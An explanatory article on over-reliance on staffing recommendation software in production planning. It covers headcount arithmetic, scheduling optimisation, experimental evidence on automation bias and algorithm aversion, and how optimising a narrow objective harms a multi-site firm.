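# Over-reliance on machine staffing recommendations in production planning

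## What does staffing software recommend, and when is reliance on it excessive?

Production planning is deciding what a firm will make, when, at which site, and with which people and machines. In their review of the field, *Marrying math and mind*, Azani, Tan and colleagues (2025) group these decisions by how far ahead firms plan. Firms generally decide once a year which resources to acquire, looking more than two years ahead. They plan the use of existing resources monthly, 6 to 24 months ahead, and plan for day-to-day customer demand weekly or daily. For the short term, planners start with a demand forecast and use it to draw up a master production schedule of products, times and sites. They then work out the raw materials the schedule requires and, last, the order in which jobs run through the machines.

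A production plan implies a staffing plan, because people have to do the work. In a warehouse or shop, which may not make any products, staffing can be most of the plan. A staffing recommender is software that forecasts work and recommends how many people, or which people, to assign to each task, shift or site. A planner or shift manager usually receives the recommendation and may be free to change it. That person can err by following a bad recommendation or by rejecting a good one.

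### From a forecast to a headcount

Suppose a warehouse has to pack tomorrow's orders. The recommender first forecasts the work: 1,200 units. It then applies a labour standard, the number of units that one person normally handles in an hour. At 30 units per person-hour,

1,200 ÷ 30 = 40 person-hours, and 40 ÷ 8 = 5 people on eight-hour shifts.

An optimiser, a program that searches for the plan with the best score, fits those hours into the site's shifts. The output is a recommended headcount, in this case five.

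Each input is an estimate, and a modest error in any of them changes the answer by a whole person. If orders come in 10 per cent above forecast, the work takes 44 person-hours, or five and a half shifts, and the site needs six people, but the screen still shows five. The same happens if tomorrow's crew includes newcomers and averages 25 units an hour (48 person-hours), or if breaks take half an hour out of every shift.

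The optimiser earns its place when demand changes through the day and shifts overlap. The standard form of the problem is:

minimise c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

subject to aₜ₁x₁ + aₜ₂x₂ + … + aₜₙxₙ ≥ bₜ for every period t, with every x a whole number, zero or more.

Here x₁ is the number of people on shift 1 and c₁ is the cost of one person on that shift. The top line is the objective, the quantity the software is set to minimise or maximise, which here is total labour cost. The number bₜ is how many people the work requires in period t, based on the forecast and the labour standard. Each a is 1 if the shift covers that period and 0 if it does not, so the second line requires enough people to be present in every period. This requirement is a constraint, a limit that a workable plan must respect.

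Real models add many more requirements, such as rest periods, required certificates and weekly hours. The review *Staff scheduling and rostering* (2004) lists workplace agreements, fairness between shifts, staff preferences and part-time work among the requirements a schedule must meet while keeping costs down. Some models also allow understaffing but add a penalty for each missing person. Whoever sets that penalty also decides, perhaps without realizing it, how often the site will be short-staffed.

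For example, a site might need five people from 6:00 to 10:00, seven from 10:00 to 18:00 and four from 18:00 to 22:00, with eight-hour shifts starting at 6:00, 10:00 and 14:00. Covering this takes at least 12 people, and two plans use exactly 12: five, three and four on the three shifts, or five, two and five. If all shifts cost the same, the two plans score equally under the staffing program's objective, and the program returns whichever it finds first. A manager who has just heard that a truck will arrive late, at 20:00, has a good reason to want five people on the last shift. The late arrival is private information, a fact relevant to the plan that the person has and the software lacks.

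### Optimisers, learned policies and language models

Computers have long been used to schedule staff, and most of the methods do not use machine learning. The literature review *Personnel scheduling* reports one survey's list of ten families of methods, ranging from manual solution through integer programming (the whole-number form above) to metaheuristics, which are search rules that look for good plans without proving they are the best. People write out the objective and the constraints in these systems, and anyone with access can read them.

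In staffing software, machine learning can supply only the forecast, or it can replace the optimiser. *Learning to Staff* (Kujanpää, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon researchers, trained a model on 31,366 past work shifts to propose moves of workers between sorting stations, with the aim of increasing units per hour. In simulators, its plans did 2.4 per cent better than the managers' recorded decisions. *Learning to Staff* warns against reading this as better than human, because a recorded decision cannot respond when the simulator drifts away from the original shift. The researchers also tested a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, by giving it a written summary of the sorting lines. With prompting alone, it did 2.0 to 3.5 per cent worse than the managers. This mid-sized model is well behind the strongest systems of 2026, so the result is weak evidence of what those could do. A smaller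 model with extra training on staffing data did 0.6 per cent better than the managers. None of these tests took place in a live warehouse.

Other designs use the language model differently. *StaffPro* (Maritan, 2025) presents a software agent that lets a manager state the objective in ordinary language and keeps updating its estimates of workers' skills and preferences from people's feedback. *An LLM-powered MILP modelling engine for workforce scheduling guided by expert knowledge* (2025) describes a system in which the language model builds the optimisation model itself, using mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which is related to the form above.

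Shops use such tools daily. Walmart (2025) announced one that ranks and recommends tasks, at first for overnight stocking, and reported that team leads now spend 30 minutes planning a shift, down from 90. The figure is an early estimate by Walmart's own managers, and it measures only time. Team leads may be saving the hour because the tool removed drudgery, or because they stopped checking the plan.

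### Commission, omission and override

Research on production planning has paid little attention to the people who receive the software's recommendations. Azani and colleagues found 34,397 articles on the design of planning systems, and only 856 of them discussed the role of humans. Much of the vocabulary for errors in relying on such software comes from aviation psychology instead.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two errors. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. They make a commission error when they follow an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or even though that information contradicts it. Both are forms of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. A planner in the packing warehouse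 makes an omission error if they never learn of a broken conveyor because no alert appeared, and a commission error if they walk past a yard full of unexpected trailers and still roster the recommended five.

Over-reliance means following recommendations when one's own judgement or another source would have been better. Under-reliance means rejecting recommendations that were better than what replaced them. An override is a person's change to, or refusal of, a recommendation, and it can be wise or foolish. These terms describe conduct, whereas trust is an attitude and may not match a person's conduct. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

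### Why the rate of following hides over-reliance

How often managers accept the software's recommendations cannot show whether they rely on it too much. The acceptance rate is easy to get, though, and a firm concerned about over-reliance will probably look at it first.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four cases, based on whether the advice is right or wrong and whether the person follows or rejects it. The table applies these cases to a recommendation of five people, and to two invented managers who each receive 100 recommendations, 80 of them right.

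| Case | Example: the software recommends five | Manager A | Manager B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice, followed | The work needs five, and five come | 80 | 60 |
| Right advice, rejected | The work needs five; the manager rosters seven and two stand idle | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong advice, followed | The work needs eight; five come and orders pile up | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong advice, rejected | The work needs eight, and the manager rosters eight | 20 | 0 |
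| Total followed | | 80 | 80 |
| Final decisions right | | 100 | 60 |

Manager A and Manager B both follow 80 per cent of the software's recommendations. Manager A accepts every good plan and rejects every bad one, while Manager B accepts every bad plan and rejects a quarter of the good ones.

Schoeffer and colleagues write the share of advice that people follow as A = A(correct) + A(wrong). The share of final decisions that are right is A(correct) + O(correct), where O(correct) is the share of justified overrides. A alone does not show how much of the advice followed was wrong, but it does limit the possible range. If the software is right in a share p of cases and the manager follows it in a share f, then the wrong advice followed, as a share of all cases, is at least f − p (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of f and 1 − p. When p and f are both 80 per cent, the range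 is 0 to 20 per cent, and the two managers are at opposite ends of it.

Manager B would have made 80 right decisions instead of 60 by accepting every recommendation. "Override more" would therefore be poor advice for someone who cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds on this distinction by separating the loss caused by relying too much or too little from the loss caused by failing to tell cases apart.

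Researchers have proposed more precise tests than the acceptance rate alone. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industrial tasks, notes that there is no agreed norm for acceptance rates and lists three signs of excessive reliance: people accept advice more often than it is right, they accept wrong advice more often than right advice, or they abandon their own correct judgements for wrong advice more often than they use right advice to correct their mistakes.

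An experiment on used-car prices shows how much the first two can miss. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether asking prices were reasonable and gave them AI advice that was right in exactly 75 per cent of cases. One group saw a single verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and the technical data, each with an explanation. The published shares, added up, show that the first group followed the advice in 64.9 per cent of cases and the second in 74.1 per cent. Final accuracy was also higher in the second group, at 66.9 per cent compared with 61.8 per cent, so the richer display appears to have helped.

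The results look worse when split by whether the advice was right. People shown the richer display followed right advice more often (77.4 per cent of the time, up from 67.8) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4 per cent, down from 43.8). The second change is less certain, because a statistical comparison across all four groups in the experiment found no significant difference in the wrong-advice cases. Still, nothing suggests that anyone got better at spotting errors. The group with the richer display passes the first two tests, since its members followed advice slightly less often than it was right and followed wrong advice less often than right advice. Yet they followed nearly two thirds of the wrong advice.

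Both groups also did worse than the AI alone, because they rejected so much good advice. Across the whole experiment, overrides of correct advice outnumbered overrides of incorrect advice by more than two to one. The participants were members of the public judging cars, so the percentages should not be applied to shift managers, but the method of counting the two kinds of override separately can be.

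Identifying the third sign, abandoning one's own correct judgement, requires knowing what the person would have decided alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines four outcomes for cases where only the person's first decision or the advice is right. If the person was right, keeping the decision is correct self-reliance and switching to the wrong advice is over-reliance. If the person was wrong, switching to the right advice is correct AI reliance and keeping the decision is incorrect self-reliance. On this stricter view, a planner who would have rostered five people anyway has not over-relied on a wrong recommendation of five. The older view, which Raees and Papangelis call traditional, counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. The stricter count attributes blame better but requires data that are harder to collect. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's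 review asked for a decision both before and after the advice. Workplaces rarely do that, and Schoeffer and colleagues observe that many real decisions include no independent human judgement before the machine's.

A staffing recommendation is a number, so a planner can move part of the way towards it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a measure of this called the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. A planner who first thought of seven workers, saw a recommendation of five and settled on six has a weight of one half. A planner can also reject a wrong number and still choose another wrong one. If the work needs eight people, changing five to six overrides wrong advice but still leaves the site short, and a table built on yes-or-no decisions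 has no row for this case.

Experimenters also know the right answer, but warehouse managers often don't, because they see only how a shift went with the number of workers they used. If five people finish on time, four might have been enough, and if the manager adds a sixth and the shift goes well, nobody learns how five would have done.

### Four degrees of machine authority

The meaning of "following" also depends on what happens when the manager does nothing. At the lowest level, the software only provides information, such as a forecast of 40 person-hours, and the planner works out the headcount. With a recommendation, the software proposes five people, and nothing happens until the planner accepts. Both are compatible with a human in command, which *Ethical AI* (Bisoi, 2025) describes as an arrangement in which the AI product is purely a tool. With a default, the software adds five names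 to the roster at six in the evening unless somebody changes them. Under enforcement, the software blocks or limits departures from its recommendation. It might refuse a sixth person or cap changes at one person per shift.

An article in the trade outlet Chief Talent Officer offers a similar scale for personnel decisions, with the levels assist, inform, recommend and determine. At the last level, the output takes effect unless someone intervenes. The article presents the scale as a management framework, not a validated instrument, and the scale has no level for enforcement. The article's account of how a tool gains authority is more useful. A hiring tool starts by summarising applications, then ranks them, then hides those below a cutoff, and then sends the rejections itself. Nobody approves the overall change, because each step is a change of settings. A staffing recommender could gain authority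 in the same way, moving from suggesting a headcount to pre-filling a form to publishing the roster automatically.

The meaning of an acceptance record depends on whether the software's plan is a recommendation, a default or enforced. A default plan takes effect unless someone changes it, so the record is the same whether a planner studied the plan and agreed with it or never opened the screen. When the plan is enforced, acceptance approaches 100 per cent whatever managers think. A site's acceptance rate can therefore rise after a switch from recommendations to defaults, even if no manager has changed their mind about the software.

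## How often do people follow wrong machine advice, and why?

Acceptance records do not show which recommendations were bad, so experimenters plant errors in the advice and count how many people follow the wrong advice. Published rates range from about 7 to about 80 per cent. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each team counted.

### Students in a flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's report for NASA gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each completed eight short flights on a desktop computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half had an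 automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong, and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

On six of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, or 41 per cent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 per cent. Any button press counted as noticing, so a miss means the student pressed nothing. On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or the map. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these, or 65 per cent, and only one student followed none. In another experiment in the same report, 144 students worked alone or in pairs and followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions, or 54 per cent.

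The 1999 abstract reports that people without the aid outperformed those who had it. That holds for the events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events, the NASA report gives the opposite result: students with the aid got 88.67 right and students without it got 83.68. The aid gained its users about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and cost them about 6 on the 12 it got wrong. That is a gain of 0.127 per good event and a loss of 0.516 per bad one. If q is the share of events that the aid gets wrong, and if people went on behaving the same way, the aid would break even when

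0.127 × (1 − q) = 0.516 × q, which gives q ≈ 0.20.

An aid that failed on more than about one event in five would therefore have done more harm than good. This calculation gives every event equal weight, although events in a cockpit or a warehouse are rarely equally important.

These students followed most of the machine's wrong instructions, even though the gauges in front of them were correct and they underestimated the machine's accuracy. On average they guessed that it was right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent.

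### Airline pilots planning a route

The classic experiment closest to production planning involved planning flights rather than watching gauges. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, a planning tool and four flights with bad weather ahead. The tool proposed whole plans, as a staffing recommender does.

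Each pilot used one of three versions. Ten pilots drew their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had all of these tools, and the computer also displayed its own route as soon as it detected a problem.

The researchers chose the third flight because the computer's automatic suggestion was poor. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it routed the aircraft between two severe storms that might merge. A staffing program makes the same mistake when it treats a forecast of 1,200 units as certain. The table shows how many pilots out of ten chose the computer's route or went the same way around the storm.

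| Flight | The computer's route | Pilots who drew their own | Pilots who could ask for a route | Pilots who saw a route automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasonable, though close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | Better than the main alternative | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | Poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | Slightly quicker, but on the side the storm was moving towards | 5 | 5 | 7 |

On the third flight, four of the ten pilots who were automatically shown the bad route chose it, compared with one of the ten who drew their own routes. With groups this small, the gap could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.3). The suggestions also helped. On the second flight, four of the pilots who drew their own routes went south into headwinds, which took about 3 per cent more fuel and eight more minutes. On the third, one of them flew around the storm and used 24 per cent more fuel than a sensible route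 required.

The pilots' behavior before choosing is more informative than the counts. Layton and colleagues call "overreliance" a shallow label, because the pilots who were automatically shown the bad route did look for others. Nine of those ten worked out more than one kind of route in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several of them drew a better route to the west, noticed turbulence on its last third, and dropped it. They then went back to the computer's route and showed no sign of weighing its main risk, that the forecast might be wrong. One pilot who chose the computer's route said afterwards that he preferred the western one.

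In the first flight, the way pilots used the screen affected how closely they examined their routes. Pilots who drew their own routes had to pick each leg, so they zoomed in, saw how close the next leg came to the storm, and began to ask what would happen if the storm moved. Six of the ten stayed farther away from it. Most of the pilots with a ready-made route looked at it on the national map and thought it seemed fine. Something similar could happen with a roster, because a manager who builds the evening hour by hour has to think about 20:00 and may remember the late truck, while one who reads a total of 12 people has no reason to.

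### Doctors and the problem of the denominator

Much of the later evidence comes from health care. The systematic review *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled controlled comparisons and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. This increase is relative, so if clinicians would get 40 cases in 100 wrong without advice, they would get about 50 wrong with wrong advice.

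Single experiments can show far larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, singles out a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Experience helped a good deal, but the very experienced readers still lost almost half their accuracy. The suggestions did not come from a real AI product, so the study measures how people respond to what they believe is machine advice, and the share of errors may not match that of any tool in use.

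*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a rate at the low end, in an experiment where pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample before seeing an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent, wrong advice moved an expert from the correct side of a 25 per cent threshold to the wrong side. Correct advice moved an expert the other way in 29 assessments, so these changes introduced slightly more errors than they corrected.

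The 7 per cent and the simulator's 65 per cent are compatible because they have different denominators. Skitka divided by the number of wrong instructions, while the pathology figure is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the advice was right or the expert's first estimate was already wrong. The rate must be higher than 7 per cent among cases where the advice could have misled someone. However, the pathology experiment has the advantage of counting only people who abandoned a correct judgement.

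*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study from routine practice of wrong computer readings of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent led to unnecessary drug treatment.

### Chatbots and "cognitive surrender"

Most of the older aids gave short instructions or alerts, whereas a chatbot gives an answer with reasons, in fluent sentences. In the Wharton School preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces both intuition and deliberate thought. They distinguish this from offloading, in which a person hands over one step, such as a calculation to a calculator, and goes on reasoning.

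Their three experiments used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has an obvious answer that is wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, always with a short explanation. (GPT-4o is an old model by now, but this hardly matters when the researchers decide which answers are wrong.)

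In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8 per cent of the time.

The 79.8 per cent figure needs two adjustments before it is compared with the others. First, it leaves out the puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If those are included, people consulted the chatbot and followed it on about 42 per cent of the puzzles for which it was set up to give a wrong answer. Second, the planted answer was the one that people tend to reach by themselves, and people without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who followed it would have made the same mistake alone.

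Final accuracy is a better guide to the harm. People without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent right. Those who had it got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to be correct, and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. Bad advice therefore cost about 14 percentage points, and good advice added about 25. On these figures, access to the chatbot would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time:

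71.0 × p + 31.5 × (1 − p) = 45.8, which gives p ≈ 0.36.

The simulator aid had to be right about 80 per cent of the time to be worth having. The difference from the puzzles is mainly due to how well people did alone. Students without an aid handled 84 per cent of the simulator events correctly and rarely failed on those where the aid was wrong, so a bad aid could make their results much worse. Most people failed the puzzles even without bad advice. The harm from a wrong staffing plan also depends on what the manager would have planned without it.

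Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 on a 100-point scale, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. A planner may therefore feel sure of a roster only because a machine recommended it, whether or not the roster is good.

Shaw and Nave's results show that people's accuracy rises and falls with the quality of the chatbot's advice, but they are less conclusive about whether people stopped thinking. "Surrender" describes a state of mind, and the main evidence for it is the answers people gave. Someone who reads the chatbot's reasoning carefully and finds it persuasive gives the same answer as someone who copies the last line. Shaw and Nave also grant that deferring to a statistically better system can be sensible.

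### Why people follow

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies from 2015 to 2025 with 19,774 participants. They found that users' knowledge of AI, their professional expertise, and the effort it takes to check an answer help explain why people follow wrong machine advice, in addition to the usual explanation of too much trust or too little attention. These causes tend to occur together in real work, and experiments separate some of them better than others.

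A long run of correct advice makes checking look like a waste of time. Suppose a check costs c, the recommendation is wrong with probability q, and an undetected error costs L. If checks always catch the error, a check is worth making when

q × L > c.

A manager does not know q and has to judge it from experience. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple rule for someone with no other knowledge, puts the chance that the next recommendation is wrong at 1/(n + 2) after n consecutive correct ones. That is about 8 per cent after ten good plans and 2 per cent after 50. A manager who reasons this way will check less and less, which is the right thing to do on ordinary days. But the rule assumes that tomorrow will resemble past days, and a staffing recommender is most likely to fail on a day that doesn't, such as when a conveyor is down or half the crew is new.

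The mammogram study was designed around this mechanism, with ten correct suggestions to establish the system's credibility before any errors appeared. But it had no comparison group that saw errors from the start, so it cannot show how much of the damage those ten caused. The simulator results also suggest that a low estimate of q is only part of the explanation. Those students estimated that the aid was wrong nearly one time in five, and they could check it by glancing at a gauge. The students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

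According to an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which Romeo and Conti summarise, the mental effort of checking matters most. The harder it is to verify that the automation is right, the more likely people are to trust it when they shouldn't. The same review found automation bias even when people had only one task, so a heavy workload, which is often blamed, is not necessary for it. The simulator results also suggest that workload was not the cause. If students had missed events because they were busy with the joystick, those with the aid should have steered better, but they did not steer significantly better. They also found the whole task just as hard as the other students did. For a staffing plan, checking may mean asking the yard how many trailers are waiting, finding out who has called in sick, and redoing the arithmetic, while pressing "accept" takes a second.

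In two experiments, time pressure made results worse but did not make people follow wrong advice more often, although Goddard and colleagues listed it among the conditions that increase automation bias. In their second experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle and others as long as they wanted. Of those who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong, 72.3 per cent followed it under time pressure and 74.6 per cent without. Time pressure still reduced accuracy on puzzles where the chatbot was available, from 51.9 to 38.9 per cent. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, wrong advice overturned correct judgements in about 7 per cent of assessments with or without time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth when the experts were under time pressure. A manager who has two minutes to approve a roster will probably make a worse decision, but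 not necessarily because they accept bad recommendations more often.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, and there is direct evidence of it among production planners. *The Influence of Cognitive Biases in Production Planning and Control*, by Bendul and Zahner, describes a German steel producer's research and development department, with 20 machines and 35 employees, where planners scheduled samples of new alloys. The planners defended their lead times, the time they allowed for each order, by pointing to figures from earlier years. They also appeared to stretch lead times in pursuit of a target of 95 per cent on-time delivery, which was far from what the department could achieve. When deliveries ran late, planners allowed more time and released orders earlier, which put more work on the shop floor, lengthened the queues, and made deliveries even later.

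This case study had no comparison group, and the anchors were old figures and targets, not machine advice. It does show that working planners anchor, and a recommended headcount of five could easily become an anchor too. It also shows why more human judgement doesn't solve the problem by itself. These planners had a scheduling system and rules limiting how often they could change lead times, but they ignored the rules when their intuition suggested otherwise, and deliveries suffered.

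The flight-planning experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of seeing a plan first, because pilots had the same weather data whichever version they used. However, on the flight with the poor suggestion, four pilots chose it after seeing it automatically, and three chose it after having to ask for a route. Seeing a plan first may matter, but 30 pilots are too few to show it.

Loss of skill works over a longer period. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation takes away routine practice at the task a person must take over when the machine fails. Failures also tend to come in unusual conditions, when the task needs more skill than usual. The essay is about industrial process control and reports no experiment. More recently, Budzyń and colleagues (2025), cited by Shaw and Nave, reported that doctors who used AI during endoscopy did worse at unaided diagnosis.

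A planner who accepts recommended headcounts for two years might likewise forget how much newcomers slow a line, and would then have no independent figure to compare with the recommendation. The simulator, flight-planning and puzzle experiments were too short to detect this. If Bainbridge is right, they understate the problem for people who use the same tool every day.

### Why people also reject good advice

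Other research finds that people also reject good machine advice. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. Participants chose whether to stake their pay on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, and some saw how the model performed before choosing. Those who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. The model was better on average, but they had also seen it make mistakes, and people forgave a human more readily for the same mistakes.

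In *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), participants made a numerical estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then received a number as advice. The advice was the same for everyone, but participants who were told it came from an algorithm moved further towards it than those who were told it came from people. This preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

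*Algorithm Appreciation* and *Algorithm Aversion* conflict less than their titles suggest, because their experiments put people in different positions. Participants in *Algorithm Appreciation* had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, while the drop in reliance in *Algorithm Aversion* appeared among people who had. The alternative to the algorithm also matters, since people may prefer an algorithm to a stranger's guess and still prefer their own judgement to both. Rejection is highest among people in the position of an experienced shift manager who has seen the software misjudge a few Mondays and is comparing its number with their own.

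People sometimes keep following a machine's advice after seeing it make errors. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer, along with a lottery entry, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3 per cent of the time, against 20.0 per cent in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, 92.2 per cent of the time against 87.6. They were better at telling good advice from bad, but they still followed most of the bad advice. Because the same participants received both pay and feedback, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

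One likely reason the results differ from those of *Algorithm Aversion* is that people can check a puzzle answer by thinking harder, but cannot check a forecast of a student's success that way. The puzzle participants also decided case by case, while those who had watched the statistical model had to accept or reject it for a whole series of forecasts. A staffing recommendation contains both claims a manager can check and claims they cannot. The manager cannot verify that 1,200 units will arrive tomorrow, but can verify that five people at 30 units an hour will not clear the trailers already in the yard. This suggests that managers will lose faith in the forecast after a visible miss but continue to overlook problems they could have found by checking, though no experiment described here has tested this.

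Managers are also more likely to notice when the software recommends too few people, because orders pile up, than when it recommends too many, which nobody records as an error. Managers who learn from the errors they see would come to distrust low recommendations more than high ones. The same site, and even the same person, can then show both over-reliance and under-reliance, much as both appeared in the used-car experiment.

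### How far students, pilots and doctors stand in for planners

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. All three differ between a simulator and a warehouse. The simulator students had gauges that were always right, so they could detect every wrong instruction. A planner has to check recommendations against a colleague's estimate, last week's figures and a look at the yard, any of which can mislead. This makes it harder to spot a bad recommendation, and also harder to say that a planner who followed one was at fault.

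Unlike the students, planners have seen hundreds of shifts and will have to live with the result. The mammogram study shows that professional knowledge gives some protection, but the amount varies. Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between a pilot's flying experience and performance with the tool. In another experiment, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots were likely to "remember" confirming signs that had never been on their displays. Similarly, managers who say after a bad shift that they checked the plan may believe it but be mistaken.

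Evidence from chatbots applies less directly to staffing recommenders. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (catlab, Clemson University, 2026) argues that the classical findings come only from trained operators working in narrow domains, and may not hold for generative AI, which untrained people use for everything. "Trained" overstates the preparation of the simulator students, who had instructions and ten minutes of practice. The distinction is still useful here because most staffing recommenders resemble the older systems, in that they do one job and the same people use them every day. For such tools, the flight-planning experiment is a better guide than the puzzles, despite its age and its 30 participants. A staffing assistant that explains its roster in conversation would be closer to the chatbot.

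*Check the box!*, a study of AI that screens job applicants, was to its authors' knowledge the first to examine automation bias in that related area of personnel work. The laboratory results give good reason to expect that some planners will follow bad staffing recommendations, including ones they had the information to reject, but they do not show how often this will happen. The 65 per cent from the simulator and the 80 per cent from the puzzles depend on errors that researchers planted in tasks with a known right answer, whereas a staffing recommender makes its own errors at its own rate.

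## How can the best plan for one objective harm other sites?

A planner can confirm that every figure in a recommendation is correct and still get a bad result, because the software maximised the wrong quantity. A hypothetical firm with two sites shows how this can happen.

### Two sites and 20 workers

Sites A and B share 20 workers. A makes parts, at 10 per worker-hour. B turns each part into a finished good, at 8 per worker-hour, and must have at least 6 workers. The firm sells only finished goods, but its staffing recommender maximises the number of units that both sites handle. With a workers at A and b workers at B, the program is:

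maximise 10a + 8b, subject to a + b = 20 and b ≥ 6.

A worker adds 10 units at A and 8 at B, so the software recommends putting as many people as possible at A, which means 14 at A and 6 at B. The table compares this plan with the alternatives, in units per hour.

| Workers at A | Workers at B | Units handled | Finished goods | Parts piling up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6 | 188 | 48 | 92 |
| 13 | 7 | 186 | 56 | 74 |
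| 12 | 8 | 184 | 64 | 56 |
| 11 | 9 | 182 | 72 | 38 |
| 10 | 10 | 180 | 80 | 20 |
| 9 | 11 | 178 | 88 | 2 |
| 8 | 12 | 160 | 80 | 0 |

Starting from 14 workers at A and 6 at B, moving one worker from A to B means 10 fewer parts and 8 more finished goods an hour. The software's score drops by 2, but the firm has more goods to sell. After five such moves, the score has fallen by 5 per cent and finished output has risen by 83 per cent. A sixth move would reduce finished output, because B could then finish 96 goods an hour but would receive only 80 parts.

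B stays open only because a rule requires it to have 6 workers. Without that rule, the software would put all 20 people at A, which would score 200 and produce no finished goods.

Productivity figures would not show the problem. Under the software's plan, each worker at A makes 10 parts an hour and each worker at B finishes 8 goods, as the labour standards predict. Across both sites, the plan yields 9.4 units per worker-hour, against 8.9 for the plan with 9 workers at A and 11 at B. A manager who moves five people from A to B appears to have made the firm less productive.

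The firm can still use the spare parts the next day. An eight-hour shift with 14 people at A and 6 at B leaves 736 of them. If a planner puts 4 people at A and 16 at B the next day, the two days together produce 1,408 finished goods, the same as two days with 9 and 11. But the objective does not include stock, so the software recommends 14 and 6 again the next morning. If the firm follows that recommendation for five days, it has 3,680 unused parts and 1,920 finished goods, instead of the 3,520 finished goods it would have made with 9 and 11.

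### Suboptimisation and bottlenecks

Economists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described this kind of failure in the early 1950s. McKean (1953), in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, defined suboptimisation as choosing from a fairly narrow list of options at any administrative level below the highest. Large organisations cannot avoid it, because top managers cannot plan every shift. However, a department can become more efficient by its own test while the firm makes less profit. McKean's examples include a sales department that maximises sales per dollar of selling expense and a foreman who tries to minimise the number of rejects each month.

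McKean was elaborating on a paper by Hitch, a RAND colleague. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, Hitch (1953) complained that analysts usually adopted the first plausible criterion that came to mind. Hitch thought a precise solution to the wrong criterion was "equivalent to answering the wrong questions".

The two-site software plans for both sites at once, but it fails because it adds up parts and finished goods as if they were interchangeable. Giving each site its own recommender would also cause trouble, because each one's scope would be too narrow. A's software would count 10 units for every extra worker and leave out the resulting loss at B.

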